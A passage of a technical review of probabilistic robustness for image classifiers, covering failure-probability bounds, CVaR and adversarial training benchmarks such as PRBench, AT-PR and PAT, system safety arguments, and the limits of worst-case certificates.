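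Every estimator with a cut-off also gives zero for any failure probability below it. With a cut-off of 10^−109, splitting would return zero for the pocket of errors described earlier, which fills a fraction 10^−3072 of the region.

### Probability bounds from a verifier

A verifier's linear bounds can give an upper bound on the failure probability without sampling. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) starts from a linear function that never exceeds the margin in the region, such as the one CROWN computes. When a random change causes an error, the margin is zero or negative, so the linear function is too. The failure probability is therefore at most the probability that the linear function is zero or negative, which is easy to bound because the function is linear.

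Let μ be the value of the linear function at the original image, and S the sum of its squared weights. If each input value changes independently and symmetrically by at most ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

failure probability ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²S)),

provided that μ is positive. The bound uses only the largest possible change, not the full shape of the distribution, so it can be loose. For the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and a margin of 160wε, it gives 1.6%, although uniform changes cause an error only about 3 times in 10 million.

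The method can prove more than a worst-case verifier because random changes partly cancel. With 784 equal weights of size w, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, a worst-case proof requires μ to exceed 784wε, while a proof that at least 99.99% of changes are harmless requires it to exceed only 120wε. The certified radius could therefore be 6.5 times as large if the linear function stayed the same as ε grew.

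The measured gains are much smaller. Weng and colleagues compared the largest radius that CROWN could certify with the largest radius at which they could prove a 99.99% success probability. The table gives averages over ten test images.

| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% |
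| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 neurons | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 11% |

The reported gain of around 75% therefore comes from shallow MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, even the larger radius is less than one colour step. Weakening the guarantee for the five-layer CIFAR-10 network from a 99.99% to a 5% success probability raised the radius only from 0.00264 to 0.00265. The linear function limits the radius because it has to stay below the margin throughout the larger region and becomes looser as that region grows.

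There is also some doubt about what the experiment measured. Weng and colleagues describe the random changes as staying within the worst-case radius, where the verifier had already proved that no change causes an error. The gains are meaningful only if the changes extended across the larger radius, as the formula allows.

The version for Gaussian noise has a clearer problem. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so this version limits the standard deviation to a third of the radius, which keeps each value inside the region 99.7% of the time. But an MNIST image has 784 values, so with independent noise at that limit, about 88% of noisy images have at least one value outside the region. The linear function may be above the margin there, so the result is an approximation and not a proof.

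A verifier can also narrow the region that needs sampling. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) first compute a set of inputs that includes every possible violation, then use importance sampling to estimate how much of that set violates the property. For the two-input classifier with margin 10 × (1.8 − a − b), all the errors lie in a corner box that makes up 1% of the square. Half of the points sampled from that box are errors, which gives the correct failure probability of 0.5%. If 3,000 draws from the box had produced no errors, the bound for the whole square would have been 1% of 0.1%, or one in 100,000. The reduction in sampling depends on the verifier ruling out most of the region, which is hard for inputs with thousands of values.

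### When the perturbation distribution is unknown

All these estimates and bounds assume that the tester knows how the random changes arise, at least in outline. Wang and colleagues instead search for a harmful distribution within a chosen set, to approximate the lowest probability of a correct answer. Their estimator works as follows:

1. A small network reads the image and outputs the settings of a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of several bell curves.
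2. The estimator draws changes from this mixture, enlarges them to the resolution of the image and keeps them within the perturbation region.
3. Training adjusts the small network to lower the classifier's margin on the changed images.
4. Plain sampling from the finished mixture estimates the probability of a correct answer.

The mixture can also be the same for every image, which is less harmful in theory because one distribution must work against all images at once. In tests with four network architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues obtained lower estimates with such a mixture than with the distributions researchers commonly assume.

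A lower estimate is more cautious but not a guaranteed minimum, because training may not find the worst mixture and a distribution outside the family may be worse. A confidence bound from the final step therefore applies only to the mixture that training found.

The failure probability also depends heavily on which noise distributions are allowed. For the linear classifier with a margin of five standard deviations, moving the centre of the noise by about 5% of the radius in the harmful direction raises the failure probability from 3 in 10 million to about one half. A tester therefore still has to decide which distributions are realistic, for example by allowing only noise that a particular camera could produce.

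### From tested images to the next one

Developers also want to know how a network will perform on images they have not tested. Mu and Lim give the name "tower robustness" to an existing measure, 1 minus the average failure probability over all images. The name refers to the tower law, by which the measure equals the probability that the network is right when both the image and the change to it are random.

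Mu and Lim prefer this average because the share of images that meet a tolerance can overstate robustness. Suppose 95% of images meet a tolerance of 10%. The network may still fail on a tenth of the changes to each of these images and on every change to the others, which would make it right only 85.5% of the time. Loosening the tolerance can also raise the reported share, but it weakens the guarantee for each image.

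They calculate a lower bound on tower robustness from that share:

1. Use the exact binomial test to check whether each test image meets a tolerance ρ, with an error level of α. Let q be the share of images that pass.
2. Allow for images that passed by luck, which gives a true share of at least (q − α)/(1 + α).
3. Multiply by 1 − ρ, because up to a fraction ρ of the changes to each remaining image may cause errors.

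With q at 95%, the bound is 69.5% when ρ and α are both 10%, and 92.1% when both are 1%. Stricter settings can raise the bound, which removes the incentive to choose a loose tolerance. The best network Mu and Lim tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a lower bound of just over 90.6%. They also give an upper bound, 1 − ρ + ρq/(1 − α), but it is close to 100% whenever the tolerance is small.

Step 2 assumes that the share of test images that pass equals the share of all images that would pass. If 95% of 500 test images pass, the true share could be as low as 93%, so a guarantee for new images needs another confidence bound. With 10,000 test images, this correction is about 0.4 percentage points.

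The tower law also allows a simpler and tighter calculation. A tester can draw one random change for each of 10,000 test images and count the errors. Each result is an independent draw of the event that tower robustness measures, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies directly. If there are 500 errors, tower robustness is at least 94.6% with 95% confidence. By contrast, the three-step bound with ρ and α at 10% cannot exceed 73.6%, even for a perfect network. Plain sampling is enough here because a few fragile images make the overall failure probability large, as Tit and colleagues point out.

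The three-step approach is more useful for combining different kinds of evidence. An image with a worst-case certificate has a success probability of 100%, so a network's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its tower robustness. A tester can count each certified image as 100% and use sampling only for the rest.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) plots the share of inputs that meet each tolerance, over a range of tolerances, because an average does not show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated on a few images. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate one such share to within a percentage point with 95% confidence, if the tester can correctly decide whether each input meets the tolerance. The inputs are drawn from a generative model, which can produce as many as needed, but the guarantee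 then covers only images from that model, not photographs in general.

Running splitting on thousands of inputs would take too long, so Li and colleagues use a normal approximation. When the radius is small, the margin under random changes is a sum of many small effects, so it roughly follows a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation determine the failure probability. For an image whose mean margin is five standard deviations above zero, 1,000 draws are enough to estimate a failure probability of 3 in 10 million to within a factor of about three. Li and colleagues use splitting to calibrate these estimates, because the normal approximation may be wrong for very rare errors. The 1,000 draws would miss a small pocket of errors, so the fitted curve would not include it.

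## Does training for probabilistic robustness beat adversarial training?

Adversarial training is meant to make networks resist attackers, but it also makes them more reliable under random noise. Other methods train for random noise directly. Which approach works better depends on how strong the noise is and whether the comparison counts images that a network misclassifies even without noise.

### From the maximum loss to a quantile

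Adversarial training lowers the highest loss that an attack can find around each training image. In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed lowering a quantile of the loss instead. For a tolerance ρ, this quantile is the lowest value that the loss exceeds for at most a fraction ρ of random changes to the image, so a few extreme changes no longer affect training.

Suppose a developer draws 20 random changes to an image. The loss is 0.1 for 17 of them and 0.3, 0.9 and 2.7 for the other three. The average is 0.28 and the maximum is 2.7. At a tolerance of 10%, two of the 20 losses may exceed the quantile, so the quantile is 0.3.

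A quantile is hard to lower by gradient descent. If the highest loss in the example fell from 2.7 to 1.7, the quantile would still be 0.3, so the training objective would not reflect the improvement. Robey and colleagues therefore use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes. Here, the improvement lowers CVaR from 1.8, the average of 0.9 and 2.7, to 1.3.

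CVaR is never below the quantile, so a low CVaR ensures a low quantile. When a classifier is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A CVaR below 0.69 therefore means the image meets the tolerance. At a tolerance of 100%, CVaR is the average loss, and it approaches the maximum loss as the tolerance shrinks.

Sorting the losses is unnecessary, because CVaR is also the lowest value over all numbers α of

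α + (average amount by which the loss exceeds α) / ρ,

where changes with a loss below α count as zero. With α = 0.3, the excesses in the example are 0.6 and 2.4, their average over 20 changes is 0.15, and the result is 0.3 + 0.15/0.1 = 1.8. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw random changes for each image in a small batch and compute the losses.
2. Adjust each image's α by gradient descent. This raises α if more than a share ρ of the losses exceed it, and otherwise lowers it.
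3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the average excess above α. Changes with a loss below α have no effect.

The original experiments, included in Robey's (2024) thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, used CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10, CVaR training kept clean accuracy close to ordinary training's and well above adversarial training's. Robey and colleagues also reported that CVaR training achieved better probabilistic robustness than the other methods and took considerably less computation than adversarial training. Later tests did not confirm all of these advantages.

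### What the theory promises

Robey and colleagues studied linear classifiers that separate two classes with normally distributed inputs. They proved that the accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness at a fixed tolerance shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows, while the loss from worst-case robustness does not shrink. This is again because random changes mostly cancel. For changes drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions, an input meets a tolerance of 1% if it is at least 0.042ε from the decision boundary, while worst-case robustness requires a distance of ε.

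Suppose the centre of each class is two standard deviations from the boundary, and ε is one standard deviation. The best achievable accuracy is then 97.7% on clean inputs, 97.5% for probabilistic robustness at a 1% tolerance, and 84.1% in the worst case. If the two classes are equally common, the same linear classifier achieves all three figures, so a special training method cannot improve on it in this case.

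A second theorem shows that, for some families of classifiers, learning with a tolerance needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, while worst-case learning needs many more. For example, a family might be defined on 1,000 well-separated points, with each classifier right everywhere except in a tiny spot near each of 500 points, and a different set of 500 for each classifier. If the data come from only 500 of the points, a worst-case learner has to see most of them before it can choose a classifier whose spots lie elsewhere. If the tolerance is larger than a spot, every classifier in the family is equally good and the learner needs no examples. The theorem does not establish that neural networks behave this way.

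Raman, Subedi and Tewari showed in 2023 that a tolerance does not always make learning easier. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner with enough examples can find a nearly optimal member of the family. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that this guarantee fails for worst-case robustness, and Raman and colleagues proved that it also fails for robustness with a tolerance.

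The sharp threshold causes the problem. Suppose all the classifiers in the family of 1,000 points also share errors that fill exactly the permitted 1% around every point. Each tiny spot then pushes a point over the limit, and the learner again has to find out which spots matter. Raman and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds again if the penalty rises gradually with the failure probability. CVaR does this when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. An input with failure probability t then has a penalty of t/ρ, capped at 1, so a tiny spot changes it only slightly.

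### Misclassified images that cost nothing

Another weakness of the quantile is that it depends only on the classifier's answers for randomly changed copies of an input, not on its answer for the input itself, as *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) points out. If a classifier gets an image wrong but gets nearly all altered copies right, the image adds nothing to the training loss. The paper gives an example with two data points, where a thin spike of the wrong class reaches one of the points. This classifier misclassifies half of the data but is still optimal because its loss is zero.

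The spike can be much larger for images than a two-dimensional drawing suggests. An ℓ∞ ball with 99% of the perturbation region's radius fills only about 4 × 10^−14 of the region's volume around a CIFAR-10 image. Under uniform noise, a classifier could be wrong everywhere in that smaller ball, including at the image itself, and still easily meet a 1% tolerance. The argument proves that such classifiers can be optimal, but not that training finds them.

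It also undermines one of the main reasons for the method, which Robey and colleagues intended as a bridge between ordinary and adversarial training. Suppose a network misclassifies 60 of 1,000 images, but 45 of those meet the tolerance because the network classifies most of their noisy copies correctly. Of the 940 images it classifies correctly, 20 fail the tolerance. Under the original measure, 15 + 20 = 35 images fail, or 3.5%. That is below the ordinary error rate of 6%, so the measure does not lie between ordinary and worst-case error.

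Bungert and colleagues correct the measure by counting an input as a failure if the classifier gets the unperturbed input wrong or if its probability of error under random perturbation exceeds the tolerance. In the example, this gives 60 + 20 = 80 failures, or 8%. The corrected rate is at least the ordinary error rate and at most the worst-case error rate. It approaches the ordinary error rate as the tolerance rises towards 100%, and the worst-case error rate as the tolerance falls to zero, apart from errors that have probability zero.

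The repaired measure is the ordinary error rate plus a penalty for correctly classified inputs that are too close to a decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues interpret this penalty as a kind of perimeter, because a longer boundary through the data puts more inputs near it. The worst-case error rate is also the ordinary error rate plus a penalty, but its penalty counts every correctly classified input within ε of the boundary.

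CVaR reduces the problem but does not remove it. At a tolerance of 1%, a misclassified pocket that fills 0.5% of the region has a penalty of 0.5, while one that fills 4 × 10^−14 of the region has a penalty of almost zero. The ordinary error rate therefore has to be added to CVaR too. CVaR has a theoretical advantage over the plain tolerance, because Bungert and colleagues proved that an optimal classifier exists for it, with or without this repair. For the plain tolerance, they proved this only for "soft" classifiers, whose answers may lie between the two classes.

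A related problem affected the published results. Zhang and colleagues examined Robey and colleagues' code for *PRBench* and found that its score for meeting the tolerance included images that the network misclassified even when unchanged. They corrected the score by excluding those images. In the example above, the corrected score is 920 out of 940, or 97.9%. Multiplying it by the clean accuracy of 94% gives 92%, which is exactly 100% minus the repaired failure rate of 8%.

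### What PRBench measured

*PRBench* compares 13 training methods across 229 networks, ten architectures and seven datasets. The table shows results for ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10. Methods that use noise or attacks in training do so at a radius of 8/255, about 0.03. The noise columns give the average share of uniform random changes that leave the network's answer correct, counting only images it classifies correctly when unchanged.

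| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 27 |
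| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |

Zhang and colleagues created KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training, to separate the effect of the attack from that of the training loss. The attack searches for the change to an image that moves the network's class probabilities furthest from those for the original. Training then applies the usual cross-entropy loss to the changed image.

By these figures, adversarial training makes networks more robust to noise than CVaR or noise training does, and its lead grows with the radius. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free". CVaR is less accurate than noise training in every column except AutoAttack, where both score zero, and takes 20 times as long to train. It is also slower than adversarial training, contrary to the original claim about computation. Zhang and colleagues drew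 20 random changes per image for CVaR, as in the original experiments.

A 20-step attack with a margin-based loss reduced the accuracy of the network trained with CVaR to zero. The network had kept an accuracy of 33.45% under 20 steps of PGD, but this apparent robustness was probably due to gradient masking.

#### Counting images that were wrong from the start

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so the next table multiplies the noise figures by clean accuracy. The result is the share of all pairs of a test image and a random change for which a network is right both before and after the change. The table also includes a network that Zhang and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise.

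| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |

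At a radius of 0.03, the ranking is almost reversed. PGD training comes last, 9.1 points behind ordinary training and 9.8 behind uniform noise training. It makes the network fail on fewer noisy copies, but it gains far fewer points this way than it loses on images the network misclassifies before any noise is added. The result is similar when each image must meet a tolerance of 1%, with 89.4% for uniform noise training, 85.2% for ordinary training and 82.2% for PGD training.

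That stricter score is less reliable than the averages, because Zhang and colleagues test each image with only 100 random changes. If 2% of all possible changes to an image cause an error, the image should fail the 1% limit, but it has about a 40% chance of showing at most one error in 100 tests and passing. The averages do not have this problem because they combine close to a million tests.

Adversarial training is better when the test noise is much stronger than the training noise. Uniform noise training falls behind PGD at a radius of 0.10. Gaussian noise training still leads at that radius and falls behind KL-PGD only at 0.12. The type of test noise also matters. When it is Gaussian, the network trained on Gaussian noise scores 86.1% against PGD's 81.0% at a radius of 0.08, but 65.8% against 76.7% at 0.12. A developer who expected such strong noise could train on it directly, but these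 comparisons don't test that.

Adversarial training has less of an advantage on large networks pretrained on other images. For the largest vision transformer in the benchmark, with 307 million parameters, multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy at a radius of 0.12 gives 89.1% for uniform noise training, 86.7% for ordinary training and 85.6% for PGD training. Uniform noise training is therefore best for this network even at the largest radius, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0%, compared with 43.05% for PGD training.

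#### The gap between training and test images

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much better each network performs on its training images than on test images, a difference called the generalisation gap. For uniform noise of radius 0.03, the gap on ResNet-18 was 11.4 points for PGD training, 6.2 for ordinary training, 4.8 for uniform noise training and 3.9 for CVaR. PGD training's gap in accuracy under a 20-step attack was 25.0 points.

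The noise gaps must include misclassified images, although the benchmark defines them using only correctly classified ones. PGD scores 99.63% on correctly classified test images, so a training score 11.4 points higher would exceed 100%. Over all images, its test score is 83.5%, and adding the gap gives a training score of about 95%. Much of the gap therefore reflects clean accuracy, which is already taken into account in the second table.

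A small gap between training and test performance is also no advantage if the test performance is poor. CVaR has the smallest gap at this radius, but uniform noise training classifies more test images correctly. The gap is still a useful warning that a network will do worse on new images than on its training images.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the smaller gap. Their bound for adversarial training contains a term that does not shrink to zero as the training set grows, because taking the maximum over perturbations makes the loss less smooth as a function of the network's weights. They state that CVaR training avoids this term because the CVaR loss is as smooth as the original loss, up to a constant.

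This explanation works for training on average noise but not for CVaR in general, as a simple example shows. Suppose the loss is 1 + aθ, where θ is a weight and a is a random perturbation drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The average loss is always 1, which is smooth in θ. CVaR at a tolerance of 1% is 1 + 0.99|θ|, which has a corner at θ = 0, just like the maximum loss, 1 + |θ|.

### Training on the widest pocket of errors

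AT-PR, the last method in the tables, adapts adversarial training to probabilistic robustness. Standard adversarial training searches for the change to an image that produces the highest loss, which may lie in a very small region of errors. Zhao compares the loss around an image to a landscape and argues that training should target the widest peak rather than the tallest, because removing a wide peak should eliminate more errors.

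In the formal version, the inner search looks for a point in the region that is the centre of the largest possible ball containing only errors. Training then tries to shrink that ball. Computing it exactly is intractable, so AT-PR approximates it:

1. Run PGD from several random starting points to find several different errors.
2. From each error, search for the nearby decision boundary to estimate how far the surrounding errors extend.
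3. Choose the error with the largest such neighbourhood and train the network on it.

*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested its method, AT-PR, on 38 networks and reported better probabilistic robustness than adversarial training achieved. *PRBench*, which used five PGD runs per image, found a small gain. Compared with PGD training on ResNet-18, AT-PR improved the noise score by 0.05 points at a radius of 0.03 and by 0.61 points at 0.12. It also raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points, and took more than five times as long.

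KL-PGD makes nearly the same trade-off as AT-PR with a sixth of the computation. Its clean accuracy is 1.2 points higher, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.8 points higher, and its noise scores are less than a point lower. Much of AT-PR's apparent advantage over PGD may therefore come from using a different attack rather than from searching for the widest pocket of adversarial examples.

Looking for the widest peak is also less helpful for images than a drawing suggests, because even a ball half as wide as the region fills almost none of it. If random changes cause errors noticeably often, nearly all of those errors lie outside any such ball, so the size of the largest ball is a poor measure of the failure probability. Training on the ball's centre may still help, as other adversarial training does, by moving the decision boundary away from the image.

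### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT; Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) presents a newer method that starts from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The paper describes the method using two probability distributions over images. One is Gaussian noise around the original image, and the other gives more probability to images with a high loss, however far they are from the original. Adversarial examples are likely under both, so the method tries to push the two distributions apart.

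The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, but it reduces to a simple statement:

failure probability ≤ average loss under noise / lowest loss of any error.

Errors cannot be common when the average loss is low, because every error has some minimum loss. With cross-entropy, that minimum is at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.07 limits the failure probability to about 10%.

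The natural way to improve this bound is to lower the average loss under random noise, as ordinary noise training does. PAT instead draws adversarial examples and, in theory, weights each one to correct for how it was chosen. With exact weights and many samples per image, its training step would equal that of noise training.

In practice, PAT behaves much more like adversarial training. It creates one adversarial example per image by starting from random pixels and taking 100 steps. Each step adds a little noise, then moves the example towards a higher loss and closer to the original image. The method then weights the examples in a batch by e^(−0.001 × loss). The theoretical coefficient, 0.42, would almost eliminate the hardest images from training, so the researchers replaced it with 0.001. The weighting therefore hardly changes anything, since an image whose loss is higher by 10 gets only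 1% less weight.

The table compares PAT with standard adversarial training at a noise scale of 0.2, the largest tested. WRN-50-2 is a wider and deeper network than ResNet-18.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | PGD attack | Noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.55% | 24.04% | 58.99% |
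| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PAT | 49.95% | 17.26% | 67.12% |

PAT does better under strong noise, but its accuracy under attack is 13.3 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 points lower on CIFAR-100. At a noise scale of 0.1, it leads PGD by only 0.2 to 1.5 points across the four combinations of dataset and network. The two methods have similar clean accuracy in the table, so including misclassified images would not change their order.

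The source of these gains is uncertain. The other adversarial methods trained on changes of at most 8/255, or about 0.03, while PAT discourages large changes but sets no fixed limit on them. PAT may do better on noise of scale 0.2 because it trained on larger changes. The comparison also leaves out noise training and CVaR, even though the theoretical bound leads directly to noise training.

The researchers credit the weighting because the score at scale 0.2 fell from 67.12% to 63.98% when they removed it on CIFAR-100 with WRN-50-2. Such small differences in weight are unlikely to explain the drop, and without repeated runs, chance is a plausible explanation. When they added the weighting to one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 42.63% for WRN-50-2, but only from 0.01% to 0.02% for ResNet-18.

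PAT takes about seven minutes per epoch on one graphics processor, or almost 12 hours for the full 100 epochs on CIFAR-10.

### Is separate training worthwhile?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate training for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use, because strong adversarial training already provides most of it. They also combine seven measures, including clean accuracy, generalisation gaps and training time, into one equally weighted score, and adversarial methods score highest. They acknowledge, however, that clean accuracy might deserve more weight for a consumer product, and resistance to attack more weight for a safety-critical one.

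Their suggestion is well supported for networks that also have to resist attackers. Networks trained with noise or CVaR have no accuracy under AutoAttack, while adversarially trained networks resist attacks and also have good robustness to noise. AT-PR matches adversarial training on both but takes much more computation, and PAT is less resistant to attacks.

For random noise alone, the evidence favours noise training over adversarial training, at least when the noise is about as strong as in training. On ResNet-18, uniform noise training classifies 93.3% of randomly perturbed images correctly at a radius of 0.03, compared with 87.2% for the best adversarial method in the table, and takes about a ninth of the time. This result supports noise training specifically, which is the simplest of the methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. CVaR, AT-PR and PAT would each need to beat both noise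 training and KL-PGD in the same experiment, with misclassified images counted as failures, to justify their extra computation.

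## What does each guarantee protect against in practice?

A worst-case guarantee covers every change in the perturbation region, while a probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of failure only for changes drawn from the distribution the tester assumed. Sensor noise, wear and ordinary variation can roughly follow such a distribution because they do not depend on where the classifier makes errors. An attacker searches for those errors, so the probabilistic bound does not protect against attacks.

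Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on a CIFAR-10 network, using only images it classified correctly when unchanged. When they raised the radius from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of uniform random changes that left the answer correct fell only from 99.71% to 97.26%, while the share of images that withstood ten steps of PGD fell from 34.91% to 0.05%. A developer who tested only with uniform noise would hardly notice the drop in robustness to PGD. Even the most harmful noise distribution they found at 16/255 left about 65% of the answers correct.

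### An attacker who can only guess

Some attackers can submit altered inputs but have no way to search for errors, so they try random changes. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% in a thousand tries, 63% in ten thousand and 95% in thirty thousand. Keeping that chance below 1% over a million tries requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100 million. Plain sampling would need 300 million runs without an error to establish that rate for one image.

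Under a probabilistic guarantee, a limit on the number of tries matters as much as the failure rate. If an attacker gets 100 tries, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 gives them about a 1% chance of success. Similarly, a four-digit bank card code is secure only because the machine keeps the card after a few wrong guesses.

The failure rate in the formula should be the rate for the inputs the attacker uses. Suppose 1% of images fail on 1 in 100 random changes and the rest never fail, so the average failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An attacker who makes one try on each of 10,000 different images has a 63% chance of at least one success, but 10,000 tries on one randomly chosen image have only about a 1% chance. An attacker who knows which images are weak needs only about 300 tries for a 95% chance.

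Attackers can also choose their own noise. For the linear classifier with a margin of five standard deviations, uniform changes take about 3.5 million tries to reach a 63% chance of success. Moving every value by the full radius, up or down at random, takes about 500 tries. If the system returns its scores, an attacker can keep each change that lowers the margin and build on it. The formula then doesn't apply, because the tries are no longer independent.

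### How a failure rate supports a safety argument

Safety engineers already work with failure rates. Zhao distinguishes systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, from those that act only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Engineers measure failures per hour for continuous systems and the probability of failure per demand for on-demand systems. Standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, set acceptable levels according to how serious a failure would be.

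Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe how to get from a classifier's failures under small changes to a figure for a whole system:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that each has a single correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell will occur in use. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile.
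3. Estimate the failure probability inside each cell, by plain sampling or multi-level splitting.
4. Multiply each cell's failure probability by its frequency and add the results. The total is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong.

Suppose an underwater robot spends 90% of its time in clear water, 9% in cloudy water and 1% in the dark, with failure rates of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 5,000, and about half of its failures happen during the 1% of time it spends in the dark.

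A fault tree then combines this rate with those of other components. If a collision requires both a classifier error and a sonar failure, and the sonar independently fails 1 time in 100, the two rates multiply to 1 in 500,000. If either failure alone could cause a collision, the rates roughly add. Engineers can also work backwards from an acceptable collision rate to the failure rate the classifier must meet.

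Dong and colleagues applied this approach to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. In their hazard analysis, they traced how a misclassified object could lead to erratic steering and a collision, and listed safeguards such as acoustic guidance. They suggest basing the acceptable risk on the record of human divers, but warn that the data may be lacking.

The estimates can also be too low. Dong and colleagues split a square containing artificial data points into 62,500 cells and estimated a misclassification rate of 0.49%, although the classifier got 1.80% of test points wrong. If the test points follow the operational profile, both figures estimate the same quantity. One likely reason they differ is that, in cells without known examples, the method treats the classifier's most common answer as correct, so it overlooks cells where the classifier is consistently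 wrong.

A low error rate per input can still mean several errors an hour. A camera system that classifies ten images a second, with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, makes 3.6 errors an hour on average. A designer might require three wrong answers in a row before the system acts on them. The risk of that is higher than the one in a trillion calculated by treating errors as independent, because consecutive images are nearly identical and an error on one makes an error on the next much more likely.

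### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Worst-case certificates protect against attackers, but only under conditions that a real system may not meet. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may do harm if users trust it too much.

One of their objections is that an altered input can also receive a certificate. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a cat by an ℓ2 distance of 0.8, and a smoothed classifier then answers "dog" with a certified radius of 0.58. The certificate is valid because every image within 0.58 of the altered picture also gets the answer "dog", but the original picture is outside that radius. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, so every input is certified even though the answer is usually wrong.

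The certificate is still useful if the operator knows how far an attacker can move an input. If the limit is 0.5, the original must lie within the certified radius of 0.58 around the altered picture, so the classifier must give both the same answer, although that answer may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept this point. Published certified accuracies avoid the problem because researchers start from unaltered test images with known labels, while the operator of a deployed system has neither.

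They also object that a certified radius helps an attacker, who can skip everything inside it and search further out. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Hiding certificates does little against an attacker who has a copy of the model, since they can compute the radius themselves. Either way, knowing the radius only saves the attacker time, because it creates no errors inside the radius.

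A more basic problem is that norm balls leave out many realistic changes. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change values along an edge between black and white by the full 255 steps, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. People would barely notice the shift, but no certificate at that radius covers it.

Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They agree that a certificate can improve security, but expect the word "guarantee" to make operators neglect other defences. Experiments on classifiers cannot test this prediction, because it is about how people will behave.

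### Rotations, patches and other regions

Certificates can also cover sets of changes other than norm balls. Some realistic changes are easier to cover than a norm ball because only a few numbers describe them. For example, there are 49 ways to shift an image by up to three whole pixels in each direction, including no shift, so a developer can run the classifier on all of them.

A rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so checking points one by one is feasible, unlike in a region with 3,072 dimensions. If the margin is at least 0.5 at every angle checked and changes by at most 2 per degree, each check covers a quarter of a degree on either side. About 40 checks then cover every rotation of up to 10 degrees in either direction. The difficult part is proving how fast the margin can change.

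Zhao lists two methods that sample random rotations and translations to bound the probability of failure. These bounds are useful when a camera is badly mounted, but not when an attacker chooses the angle.

A classifier can defend against patches, such as a sticker on a road sign, by classifying parts of the image separately and taking a vote. Suppose it classifies 32 overlapping strips of a CIFAR-10 image, each four columns wide, with one starting at every column and wrapping around at the edge. A patch five columns wide touches at most eight strips, so it can move at most eight votes from the winner to the runner-up. The patch therefore can't change the answer if the winner leads by more than 16 votes.

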